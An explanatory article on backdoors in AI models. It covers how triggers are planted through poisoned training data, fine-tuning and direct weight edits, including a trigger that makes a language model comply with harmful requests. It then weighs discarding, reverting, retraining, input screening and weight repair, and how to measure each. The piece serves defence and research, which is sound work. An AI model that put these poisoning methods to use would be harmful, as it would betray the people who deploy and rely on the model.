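# The cost of removing a backdoor from an AI model, and of discarding the model instead

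## What a backdoor is and why the model still works well

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. A trigger can be a patch of pixels in a photograph or an odd phrase in a sentence. The planted behaviour can be a wrong label, gibberish, or an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans". Whoever finds a backdoor has to choose between discarding the model and trying to repair it, which is hard because the model is usually good at everything else.

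Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple computing units called neurons, and the strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights. During training, a program feeds the network many examples and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. Everything the model has learned, including the backdoor, is stored in the weights. Nothing marks which weights serve which purpose, so an engineer can't simply delete the backdoor as they could delete a malicious line from an ordinary program.

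### A sticker on a stop sign

In one of the earliest backdoor experiments, described in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs in the training set, pasted a yellow square on each copy, about as big as a Post-it note would look on the real sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the original and altered photographs together.

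The training procedure treats doctored and genuine pictures alike. It reduces the error across all of them, so the network learns to recognize ordinary signs and also to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. The finished detector got 89.3% of ordinary signs right on average, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

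Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer of the network that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. The other neurons worked as before, so the network's ordinary performance suffered little. The separation is not always this clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes large networks with far more capacity than their task requires. In these networks, the backdoor's effect is spread thinly across the weights and blends into the noise of the redundant ones. The spare capacity lets a model learn a second, secret task without getting worse at the first, but it also makes the secret task harder to find.

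Later attackers have varied every part of this method. Some triggers are invisible to the eye, and some work only on images of one class. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks, such as the stop sign attack, from "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the correct label in place, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistake.

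### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that a backdoored classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the planted behaviour. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines both formally. For a model F and a test image x with true label y, clean accuracy is how often F(x) = y. ASR is how often F(x + Δ) = z, where x + Δ is the same image with the trigger on it and z is the label the attacker wants.

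Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal, and a backdoor makes it answer "cat" when a small patch appears in the corner. A tester runs 1,000 unpatched photographs through it, 100 of each animal, and it labels 930 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. The tester then adds the patch to the 900 photographs that do not show cats, and the classifier labels 873 of them "cat", so the ASR is 97%. The tester leaves out the 100 cat photographs because "cat" is the right answer for them, and including them would inflate the ASR. A classifier trained without the backdoor might score 93.5% on the first test and mistake nine of the 900 patched animals for cats, an apparent ASR of 1%. A perfect repair would bring the backdoored model to about those figures.

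The same two measures also apply to text, though less well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their ASR is the share of triggered outputs that switch, and their clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free outputs that do not. A model could score 100% on clean accuracy and still write poor English. A broader term, benign utility, refers to how well a model does its ordinary work on inputs without a trigger. An, Chou and colleagues (2023) use it in *Elijah*, their work on image generators. Clean accuracy is a fair stand-in for benign utility in a classifier, but generators and language models need finer measures.

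### How a backdoor gets into a model

The stop-sign attack used poisoned training data. This method worries developers of language models most because they collect much of their text from the public web. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights, in effect) from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

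*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data on command, because gibberish is a simple behaviour and the models were much smaller than frontier ones. Souly and colleagues did produce a more harmful behaviour by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which a developer trains an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

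An attacker who holds the finished weights can change them directly instead of poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method, BadEdit, that treats one part of a language model as a store of keys and values. The attacker works out which key the trigger produces, computes a value that would make the model give the desired output, and writes the pair into the weights. BadEdit's inventors needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and reported a negligible loss of ordinary performance with an attack success rate (ASR) often near 100%. Attackers can also tamper with a model after deployment. Gao and colleagues cite attacks in which a malicious process on a shared server flips bits of the model in memory.

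Most organisations are most likely to acquire a backdoored model by downloading it. An attacker takes a popular free model, plants a backdoor by fine-tuning it, and uploads the result under a similar name. An and colleagues imagine a start-up that adapts such an image generator and sells access to it, until the attacker uses the trigger to make the service produce an illegal picture. The backdoor may still have an effect after the model is adapted to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored American sign detector to classify Swedish signs. The new classifier scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while the equivalent classifier built from a clean model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor now lowered accuracy instead of forcing one chosen label.

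Gao and colleagues note that a backdoor can also come from a compromised software library, a dishonest contractor who runs the training, or a few malicious participants when many devices train one model together. An attacker can also alter the network's architecture, though Reese and colleagues consider this easier to catch because a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that nobody was currently seeing hidden triggers outside the laboratory. Their checks of models in public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, though the team had seen cruder threats, such as model files that run malicious code. Almost all the evidence about removing backdoors therefore comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, with triggers they already knew.

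### Why attackers keep the model good

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if someone uses the model, so the model has to work well enough to be accepted. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the delivered model on private validation data and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a set target. The attacker must meet that target without seeing the data. A backdoored model passes because the validation data doesn't contain the trigger. By contrast, Gao and colleagues explain, older kinds of data poisoning lower the model's overall accuracy, which makes the attack noticeable.

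Attackers face a trade-off between the backdoor's reliability and the model's ordinary performance. When Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits, training it on a larger share of doctored images made the backdoor more reliable but the model slightly worse at its ordinary work. Some triggers also reduce ordinary accuracy more than the yellow square did. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the sign detector's average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who looked only at the average might have accepted the model. Attackers aim for high benign utility and usually get it, but it is worth checking in each case.

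Because the attacker takes care to make the model good enough to pass the acceptance test, the model is also worth having for its owner. An and colleagues observe that refusing to deploy it also throws away the benign utility it has learned.

### Detecting a backdoor, recovering the trigger, removing it

Discussions of backdoor "defence" often run together three jobs that need different tools and can succeed or fail separately.

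Detection means determining whether a model has a backdoor, which does not require knowing the trigger. Some TrojAI teams trained a small classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones using summary statistics of their weights, such as averages and matrix norms. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes a defender with even less access, who has no data and can only query the last stage of the network and read its scores. This defender tries to determine whether the model is backdoored and which class the attacker targeted, but never learns what the trigger looks like.

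Defenders usually recover the trigger through trigger inversion, which uses only the model to search for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. For an image classifier, the defender takes each label in turn and looks for a small patch that makes the model assign that label to pictures of other classes. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that label is suspect. However, such a search nearly always returns something. Reese and colleagues found that models nobody has attacked can have "natural trojans", weak spots that come from shortcuts in the training data, such as an association between cows and grass. An and colleagues therefore first search for a candidate trigger, then test whether the images it produces look suspiciously alike, and only then decide whether the model has a backdoor. Even when that decision is correct, the recovered pattern may only approximate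 the one the attacker chose.

Removal, or repair, changes the weights so that the trigger no longer works. Screening inputs for triggers while the model runs leaves the backdoor in place. A defender can attempt removal without doing either of the other jobs, which Gao and colleagues call "blind" removal. Reese and colleagues warn that if the model was clean all along, the repair will have reduced its accuracy somewhat for no reason. A defender without the trigger also can't compute the ASR, which requires triggered inputs, and so has no direct way to tell whether the repair worked.

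### What the defender has to work with

Removing a backdoor requires access to the model's weights and permission to change them. A company that rents a model through a provider's interface can send inputs and read outputs but cannot repair the model. Abad and colleagues call this the black-box case. In the white-box case, the defender has the weights, the training procedure and the training data. Most real situations fall between the two.

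*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean reference data (trusted examples without triggers) from the same distribution as the training data. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the field, but they think it unrealistic to expect someone who downloads a public model to have clean examples from its actual training set. It is more reasonable to assume that they have similar data from elsewhere. The owner of an image generator can also use it to produce reference images.

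The full training data is harder to get. TrojAI focused on finished models because organisations that acquire a model from a vendor or repository often know little or nothing about how its makers trained it. Even a developer who has all the data may not know that some of it is poisoned, let alone which 250 documents among many millions are.

Two other assets, the trigger itself and a clean earlier version of the model, are rarer and very useful. A defender might learn the trigger from an attack caught in progress or from poisoned examples found in the data. Reese and colleagues report that detection became significantly easier when the backdoored models descended from one known source model, because the defender could examine how each model's weights differed from the source's. The defender can also go back to a clean earlier version if the repair fails.

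Most repairs build on two operations, fine-tuning and pruning. Fine-tuning is the same further training that attackers use to plant backdoors. A defender fine-tunes the model on clean reference data, hoping to shift the weights so that the model loses its response to the trigger but keeps the ordinary skills that the data exercises. Pruning switches off selected neurons, channels (groups of neurons that detect the same visual feature) or attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another). It relies on some neurons firing only for the trigger, as Gu and colleagues saw in the stop-sign detector. If a neuron serves both the backdoor and the ordinary task, switching it off makes the model somewhat worse at the ordinary task.

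## What can be done with a backdoored model, and what each choice costs

The safest thing to do with a backdoored model is not to use it, and An and colleagues accept that this prevents the harm. Their case for repair depends on how much benign utility the owner would lose by discarding the model. The start-up in their example could download and adapt a different image generator. It would lose the work it had put into adapting the first one, but somebody else paid for the original training. The case is stronger for a developer who trained the model and has no comparable replacement.

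The US government also wanted to keep backdoored models in use. Its TrojAI programme began with detection and, according to Reese and colleagues, added a second phase in 2022 that included removal. The aim was to disable the trigger with so little change in accuracy that people could still deploy the tampered model. The programme's teams found ways to reduce the threat, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved scientific problem. They warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

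An owner who doesn't want to discard the model can go back to an earlier version, retrain on filtered data, screen the model's inputs, or edit its weights. There is no well-known case of a developer publicly withdrawing or repairing a production model because of a backdoor, so cost estimates for these options have to come from laboratory experiments and arithmetic.

### Discarding the model

Discarding a model requires no access to its weights or training data, so a company that rents a model through a provider's interface can do it as easily as a company that owns one. Doing so ends the risk from that model, but a replacement may have the same backdoor if it is built from the same poisoned base model or trained on the same poisoned text.

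The main cost of discarding a model is replacing it. This costs almost nothing if an equally good model is free to download, but it can be very expensive if the developer has to train a new one. Frontier developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but the computation it requires can be roughly estimated. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Souly and colleagues trained their main models on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At that ratio, D = 20N and the total is 120N², so a model with ten times as many parameters takes a hundred times as much computation to train.

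Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, tested several ways of removing backdoors from language models with 4 billion parameters. The simplest was to fine-tune the model five times over on the same 100 clean examples. Each example had at most 1,024 tokens, so the repair processed at most 512,000 tokens. The table compares this repair with three training runs, assuming a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

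| Job | Tokens processed | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 400-billion-parameter model | 8 trillion | 13 million hours | $27 million |
| Train a 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 14,000 hours | $28,000 |
| Train a 4-billion-parameter model | 80 billion | 1,300 hours | $2,700 |
| Fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model to repair it | 512,000 at most | about 30 seconds | 2 cents |

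Real training bills are usually higher, because developers often train on much more text than this ratio suggests and also pay for failed runs, data and staff. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the bill. The repair would take longer than 30 seconds in practice, because small jobs use a chip inefficiently. Even so, training the 4-billion-parameter model from scratch would still be much more expensive than repairing it, because it takes more than 150,000 times as much computation.

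Kim and colleagues found that this cheap repair often left the backdoor in place. Their own method was much more successful and requires no training. It runs a few hundred prompts through the model and then calculates a change to the weights, but the defender must already know the trigger.

### Going back to an earlier version

The owner loses little by discarding a backdoored model if the backdoor was added late and a clean earlier version still exists. Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA, where BA is multiplied by a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold only 65,536. The added matrices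 are called an adapter. If the backdoor is in the adapter, the owner can delete the adapter and get the original model back exactly.

Most experiments on removing backdoors from language models plant them through a late fine-tune, often with an adapter. Kim and colleagues mostly used rank-8 adapters, trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples, on versions of Gemma and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so a real defender could replace a backdoored copy with the original. The researchers instead assume that the defender has the backdoored weights but neither the clean base model nor the training data. Even so, several of the repairs they compared trained the backdoored adapter further, so the adapter was still separate from the base model and the researchers could have deleted it.

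The assumption is still reasonable in some real cases. An attacker can add BA into W and publish only the sum, or fine-tune all the weights without an adapter, so that the user has no adapter to delete. The user may not know which version of which model the attacker started from. The late fine-tune may also contain something valuable. Suppose a hospital adapts a free model to its own reports, and an outsider has slipped poisoned examples in among them. Going back to the free model removes the backdoor, along with everything the model learned about the hospital's work. In the laboratory models, the fine-tune exists mainly to plant the backdoor, so reverting would lose almost nothing. The experiments are therefore most relevant to owners who are in the hospital's position or who have no clean version to go back to.

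Going back to an earlier version is harder when the poison was in the original training text, because every finished version of the model was trained on it. A developer who saved copies of the weights during training, known as checkpoints, may still have an early one that is safe. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts to work once the model has been trained on a certain number of poisoned documents. If an attacker scattered 250 of them evenly through the text, a checkpoint from 40% of the way through would come after about 100, which was too few to plant a working backdoor in their experiments. The developer would then have to repeat the other 60% of the training on clean text. To choose a safe checkpoint, the developer also needs to know roughly how many poisoned documents there were, and usually doesn't.

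An older version may also perform worse. A checkpoint from before the last stages of training has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and an earlier release lacks later improvements. An owner who goes back to an older version accepts these weaknesses to avoid the backdoor, and still has to make sure that version is free of backdoors.

### Retraining on filtered data

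Retraining the model without the poisoned examples seems like the most thorough solution. It requires the full training data, the original training code, and about as much computation as the first run. Almost no one who downloaded the model or bought it from a vendor has all of these. A developer who does must still find the poisoned examples first, and there may be very few of them.

Souly and colleagues based the finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough on 72 models. They trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of these 24 combinations three times, with different random seeds.

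The researchers measured the gibberish that followed the trigger by its perplexity, a score that is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model. They compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size showed a rise of more than 200 at the end of training. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the backdoor.

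The 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion, so about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on more text.

Wrongly discarding 1% of the clean documents hardly matters at this scale, but missing poisoned documents is a serious error. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents and the filter catches 60% of them. The remaining 100 would probably be too few to create a backdoor. But if the attacker plants 1,000, the same filter leaves 400, which is more than enough. Adding another 750 documents to the public web takes an attacker little effort, so a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document to be reliable.

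Souly and colleagues point out one advantage for the defender, who can study both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. If the defender knows the trigger phrase, a text search may find every document that contains it. But Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who trained a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts without including those prompts in the training text, so a search for them would find nothing.

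Developers can also continue training the backdoored model on clean text, which is cheaper than starting again. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps with a 6.9-billion-parameter model containing their English-to-German backdoor, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though the backdoor was almost perfectly reliable at the start in each case. They tested only three cases, too few to predict how long another backdoor would last.

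They also did not test whether a backdoor from the original training text survives the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Some of these backdoors may fade without repair, but a developer would have to test for that.

Retraining is much more practical when the poison is in the fine-tuning data, because the developer can keep the clean base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Extra clean data gives little protection here either. Souly and colleagues increased it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with little effect on the attack. But people can check 100,000 examples far more carefully than a large part of the public web.

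### Screening the inputs

An owner can also keep the model as it is and try to block the trigger while the model runs. The owner can refuse to process inputs that look suspicious (rejection) or slightly alter every input in the hope of destroying any trigger in it (purification).

Reese and colleagues describe several rejection methods from TrojAI. A team at the contractor Peraton altered clean inputs in many ways and recorded how the model's output scores usually responded. Their system alters each new input in the same ways and rejects it if the scores respond unusually. It works from the model's outputs, so the defender doesn't need to change the weights. For purification, a team at Boston University blurred images slightly, because many triggers consist of fine detail that blurring removes. Blurring needs no access to the model, so even a customer renting the model could do it. It would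 probably do little against a trigger without fine detail, such as a colour filter over the whole photograph.

A team from the research institute SRI compared screening with a simple form of repair. They trained a separate network to compare a classifier's activations (the outputs of its neurons) on a new image with those on 300 reference images. One version of this network determines whether to reject the image. Another corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer instead of rejecting the image. The team tested both versions on image classifiers, alongside a method that prunes weights.

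| Method | ASR on backdoored models | Clean accuracy of backdoored models | Clean accuracy of models with no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Screening did better on every measure. The last column shows the effect of a false alarm: pruning reduced the clean accuracy of models without a backdoor to only 51%, while screening hardly affected it. But simple pruning is a weak baseline, and the SRI team trained its network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had known backdoors. Most defenders, such as someone with a single suspicious model, have no such collection. In a separate test of the version that corrects activations, replacing suitable reference images with images from another domain raised the ASR from about 18% to 29% and lowered clean accuracy from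 97% to 90%.

Screening also has drawbacks for as long as the model is in use. A rejection system turns away some legitimate inputs, which may be tolerable in a photo app but not in a car that has to read road signs. For language models, Kim and colleagues describe systems that replace suspicious tokens as the model writes, or adjust its activations. These systems add computation to every answer and often need a second, clean model for comparison. Using a second model this way makes sense mainly when it is smaller or weaker than the first, since otherwise the owner could use the clean model alone.

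If someone copies the model and runs it without the screen, the trigger works again, and it may also work if another team adapts the model for a new product. Screening therefore suits an owner who controls every place where the model runs better than one who wants to publish it. It can also give the owner time to repair the model. Reese and colleagues suggest using a filter that takes little compute to set suspicious inputs aside, then using those inputs to correct the model offline. If one of them contains the real trigger, the defender has the information that makes repair easiest.

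### Editing the weights

Most edits need clean reference data as well as the model's weights. Ordinary photographs are cheap to collect, but Reese and colleagues note that medical images and other specialised data can be expensive and hard to obtain. Generated images can sometimes replace real ones. The repair that An and colleagues tested worked about as well with generated images as with 10% of the real clean data.

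The editing itself uses little computing power, and some methods change only a tiny part of the model. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) repaired image classifiers by training a small adapter that teaches the model to ignore a reconstructed trigger. Their method changes 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, compared with 8 million to 87 million for methods that adjust the whole model. Its peak graphics memory use is also 2.3 to 8.4 times lower, so a defender can run it on cheaper hardware. Every method in their comparison had access to clean data equal to 5% of the original training set.

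The work before and after the edit can take far more resources than the edit itself. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, searching for it may take a lot of computation, which Reese and colleagues list as one of the main weaknesses of trigger inversion. The search can also flag a class the attacker never targeted. Arazzi and Nocera estimate that each time their method removes a suspected backdoor from such a class, the classifier loses about two points of accuracy on clean inputs.

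Afterwards, the defender has to find out what the edit damaged. Kim and colleagues tested their repaired language models on five standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, science and instruction-following. The benchmarks contain 27,116 items in total, about 270 times the number of examples in the simple fine-tuning repair. The researchers also gave each model 749 harmful requests to see whether it still refused them. An organisation that uses its model for specialised work would also need its own tests, and people to write and check them.

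Once the edit is finished, the model runs as fast as before and the owner can pass it on without a screen. But the model loses some ability, and part of the backdoor may remain. Both the loss and what remains of the backdoor vary widely from model to model. The classifiers that Arazzi and Nocera repaired had an average clean accuracy of 78.2% and an average attack success rate (ASR) of 19.9%. Half of them had an ASR below 10%, but a few repairs went badly and raised the average. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended across images of handwritten digits, it still worked on almost half of the triggered images after the repair.

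## Measuring the model before and after a repair

Before changing any weights, the owner should save a copy of the model and test it. Without baseline scores from this test, the owner can't tell which weaknesses the repair caused and which the model already had, or how much of the backdoor is gone. An attack success rate (ASR) of 45% after a repair is a large improvement if the rate was 95% before, but a small one if it was 50%.

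### What to compare the repaired model with

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares each repaired classifier with the backdoored model it came from. The owner always has that model, and the comparison shows how much the repair itself harmed performance. The alternative is to compare the repaired model with a similar, unpoisoned one. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a defence as damaging if it leaves the model performing much worse than a model without a backdoor.

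A repaired model can be more accurate than the backdoored model but less accurate than one that was never poisoned. Suppose a backdoored classifier has a clean accuracy of 90%, the repaired version 91%, and a never-poisoned version 93%. The repair has raised accuracy by one point, but the model is still two points below the never-poisoned version.

Repairs sometimes raise scores. Song and colleagues' largest gain was 5.17 points, on a classifier that had started at 63.57%. The repair included further training on clean images, which probably taught the model something it had not fully learned the first time. *BackFlush* (2026), which presents a removal method for language models, reports clean accuracy slightly above its baseline of about 99%, and attributes the gain to removing a backdoor that had occasionally activated on clean inputs. Such a gain doesn't show that the model is now as good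 as one that was never attacked. Researchers can check by training a clean model for comparison, but most owners can't.

### Testing triggered and clean inputs separately

The tester has to report the results on triggered and clean inputs separately, and neither set should contain examples that the defender used to make the repair or to choose its settings. Most repairs have a setting, such as how many neurons to prune. If the defender tries ten values and picks the one that scores best on the test data, that score will be partly luck.

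It also helps to measure how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned language models, reports the ASR both with and without it. Suppose a repaired model answers 8% of harmful requests when the trigger is present. If it also answers 8% when the trigger is absent, the trigger no longer makes a difference, and the remaining 8% is an ordinary safety problem. *ToxScreen* also scores different attacks differently. For a backdoor that makes a model hostile towards a particular company or person, the researchers count only the answers that discuss the target.

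Small test sets produce imprecise estimates. If a tester measures an attack success rate of 50% on 100 prompts, the margin of error is about ten points either way. It shrinks to six points with 256 prompts and three with 1,000. Even if the trigger fails on all 100 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Classifiers: average accuracy and the worst class

Researchers usually measure damage to a classifier by the drop in its clean accuracy, reported either in percentage points or as a percentage of the original accuracy. One repair that Song and colleagues tested lowered clean accuracy from 66.39% to 64.48%, a drop of 1.91 points, or 2.9% of the original accuracy. For a very accurate model, the number of errors can be more informative. Another repair lowered a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by 1.01 points, from 97.51% to 96.50%. Its error rate rose from 2.49% to 3.50%,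 so it made about 40% more mistakes.

The classifier's 1.91-point drop in accuracy is an average across 100 image classes. Its accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points, but this lowered the average by only 0.52 points because the test set has the same number of images in each class. A repair that makes a model less likely to give the attacker's chosen label can also make it miss images that belong in that class.

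Gains in some classes can completely hide losses in others. A different repair lowered accuracy on one class of a 100-class model by about 25 points, but its results were excellent by the usual measures. It reduced the model's ASR to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points.

Song and colleagues define the loss for a class c as

D_c = max(0, A_c before − A_c after)

where A_c is the clean accuracy on that class. A class that improves counts as zero, so it can't cancel out a loss elsewhere. They report the largest of these losses and also the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, which shows whether the damage is confined to one class or affects many. For the repair that cost one class 52 points, the 20 worst-hit classes lost an average of 12.43 points.

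An owner can't predict which classes will need checking after a repair. Song and colleagues tested 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, most of them three times. In 36 of the combinations, the attacker's target class was never the most damaged one. Different repairs of the same model also tended to damage different classes.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 100 test images each, so misclassifying five more images from a class lowers its accuracy by five points. The worst of 100 classes will also look bad partly by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain a loss of 52 points, or even 25.

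A drop in one class's score lowers the average less when the model has more classes. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences in their review on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. With ten classes, the same drop lowers the average ten times as much as it would with 100. The owner of a classifier with hundreds of classes therefore needs class-by-class scores more than most published experiments suggest.

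### Image generators: change in FID

An image generator has no right answers to count. Researchers usually compare a large batch of its images with a batch of real ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network, already trained to recognize objects, converts each image into a list of numbers called features. For each batch, the tester computes the average of the features, m, and a matrix, C, that records how much they vary and how they vary together. Then

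FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr means the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A lower FID is better, so a repair that raises it from 10 to 12 has made the images less like real ones.

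FID scores from before and after a repair are comparable only if the tester uses the same real images and the same number of generated ones each time, because smaller batches tend to produce a higher FID. The score also describes the batch as a whole, so a generator that can no longer draw bicycles may score almost as well as before if few of the images should contain one. FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a model that draws good dogs when asked for cats, and good cats when asked for dogs, could get an excellent score.

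### Language models: several partial measures

No single score covers all the kinds of work language models do. The simplest check is a benchmark. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and *ToxScreen* uses a set of school science questions called ARC. These tests take little compute and are easy to mark, but a model can pick the right letter without being able to write a useful answer. A model that guesses also scores about 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options.

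A tester can measure the quality of written answers by asking people or another AI model to judge them. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks across a text instead of working from left to right. The judge compares the backdoored and repaired models' answers to the same clean prompt, shown in random order so that it can't favour one side. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, relevance and fluency, then picks a winner or declares a tie. This method comes closer to measuring what users care about, but the judge can miss factual errors, and most of the paper's tests use only 50 prompts for each combination of trigger and planted behaviour.

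A tester can measure perplexity without a judge by giving the model a fixed text and recording the probability it assigns to each actual next token. Perplexity is exp(−average of log p), where p is that probability. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. The result depends heavily on the text. *BackFlush* uses TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and a model could lose most of its knowledge of chemistry and still predict those stories well.

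KL divergence compares two models' predictions directly. If the original model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, and the repaired model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. For example, if there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives them 90% and 10% while the repaired model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Averaged over many clean prompts, KL divergence reveals shifts too small to change a benchmark answer. But it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or damage, and a low divergence from a poor original model doesn't mean the repaired model is good.

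None of these measures covers safety. A repair might leave a model's knowledge intact but make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the tester should also measure how often the model gives harmful responses to requests without the trigger, both before and after the repair. When the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. This rule is easy to apply, but it also counts gibberish as a success. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs a matching set of harmless requests that the model should answer.

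### Fidelity: one score for removal and utility

Anyone who wants to rank many repairs needs to combine these measurements somehow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the competitions in the TrojAI programme, and Reese and colleagues give the formula for its main score, called Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

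The ASR term is the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removed, and the accuracy term is the share of ordinary performance that survived. For language models, the programme used MMLU scores in place of accuracy. If a model never had a backdoor, the ASR term counts as 1, so only the accuracy term affects the result.

Take a language model with an ASR of 90% and an MMLU score of 60%, and two invented repairs.

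| | ASR after | MMLU after | Share of backdoor removed | Share of performance kept | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 9% | 54% | 81/90 = 0.90 | 54/60 = 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Repair B | 17.1% | 60% | 72.9/90 = 0.81 | 60/60 = 1.00 | 0.81 |

The two repairs tie, though repair A lowers the model's MMLU score by a tenth and the trigger works almost twice as often after repair B. An owner whose model could cause an accident would probably choose A. If the backdoor only produces gibberish, B may be the better choice. Reese and colleagues let the user decide how much of each loss is acceptable.

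Fidelity also overstates how much ability a ruined model retains. If a repair destroyed the backdoor along with everything the model had learned, the MMLU score would fall to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but fidelity would still be 25/60, or 0.42.

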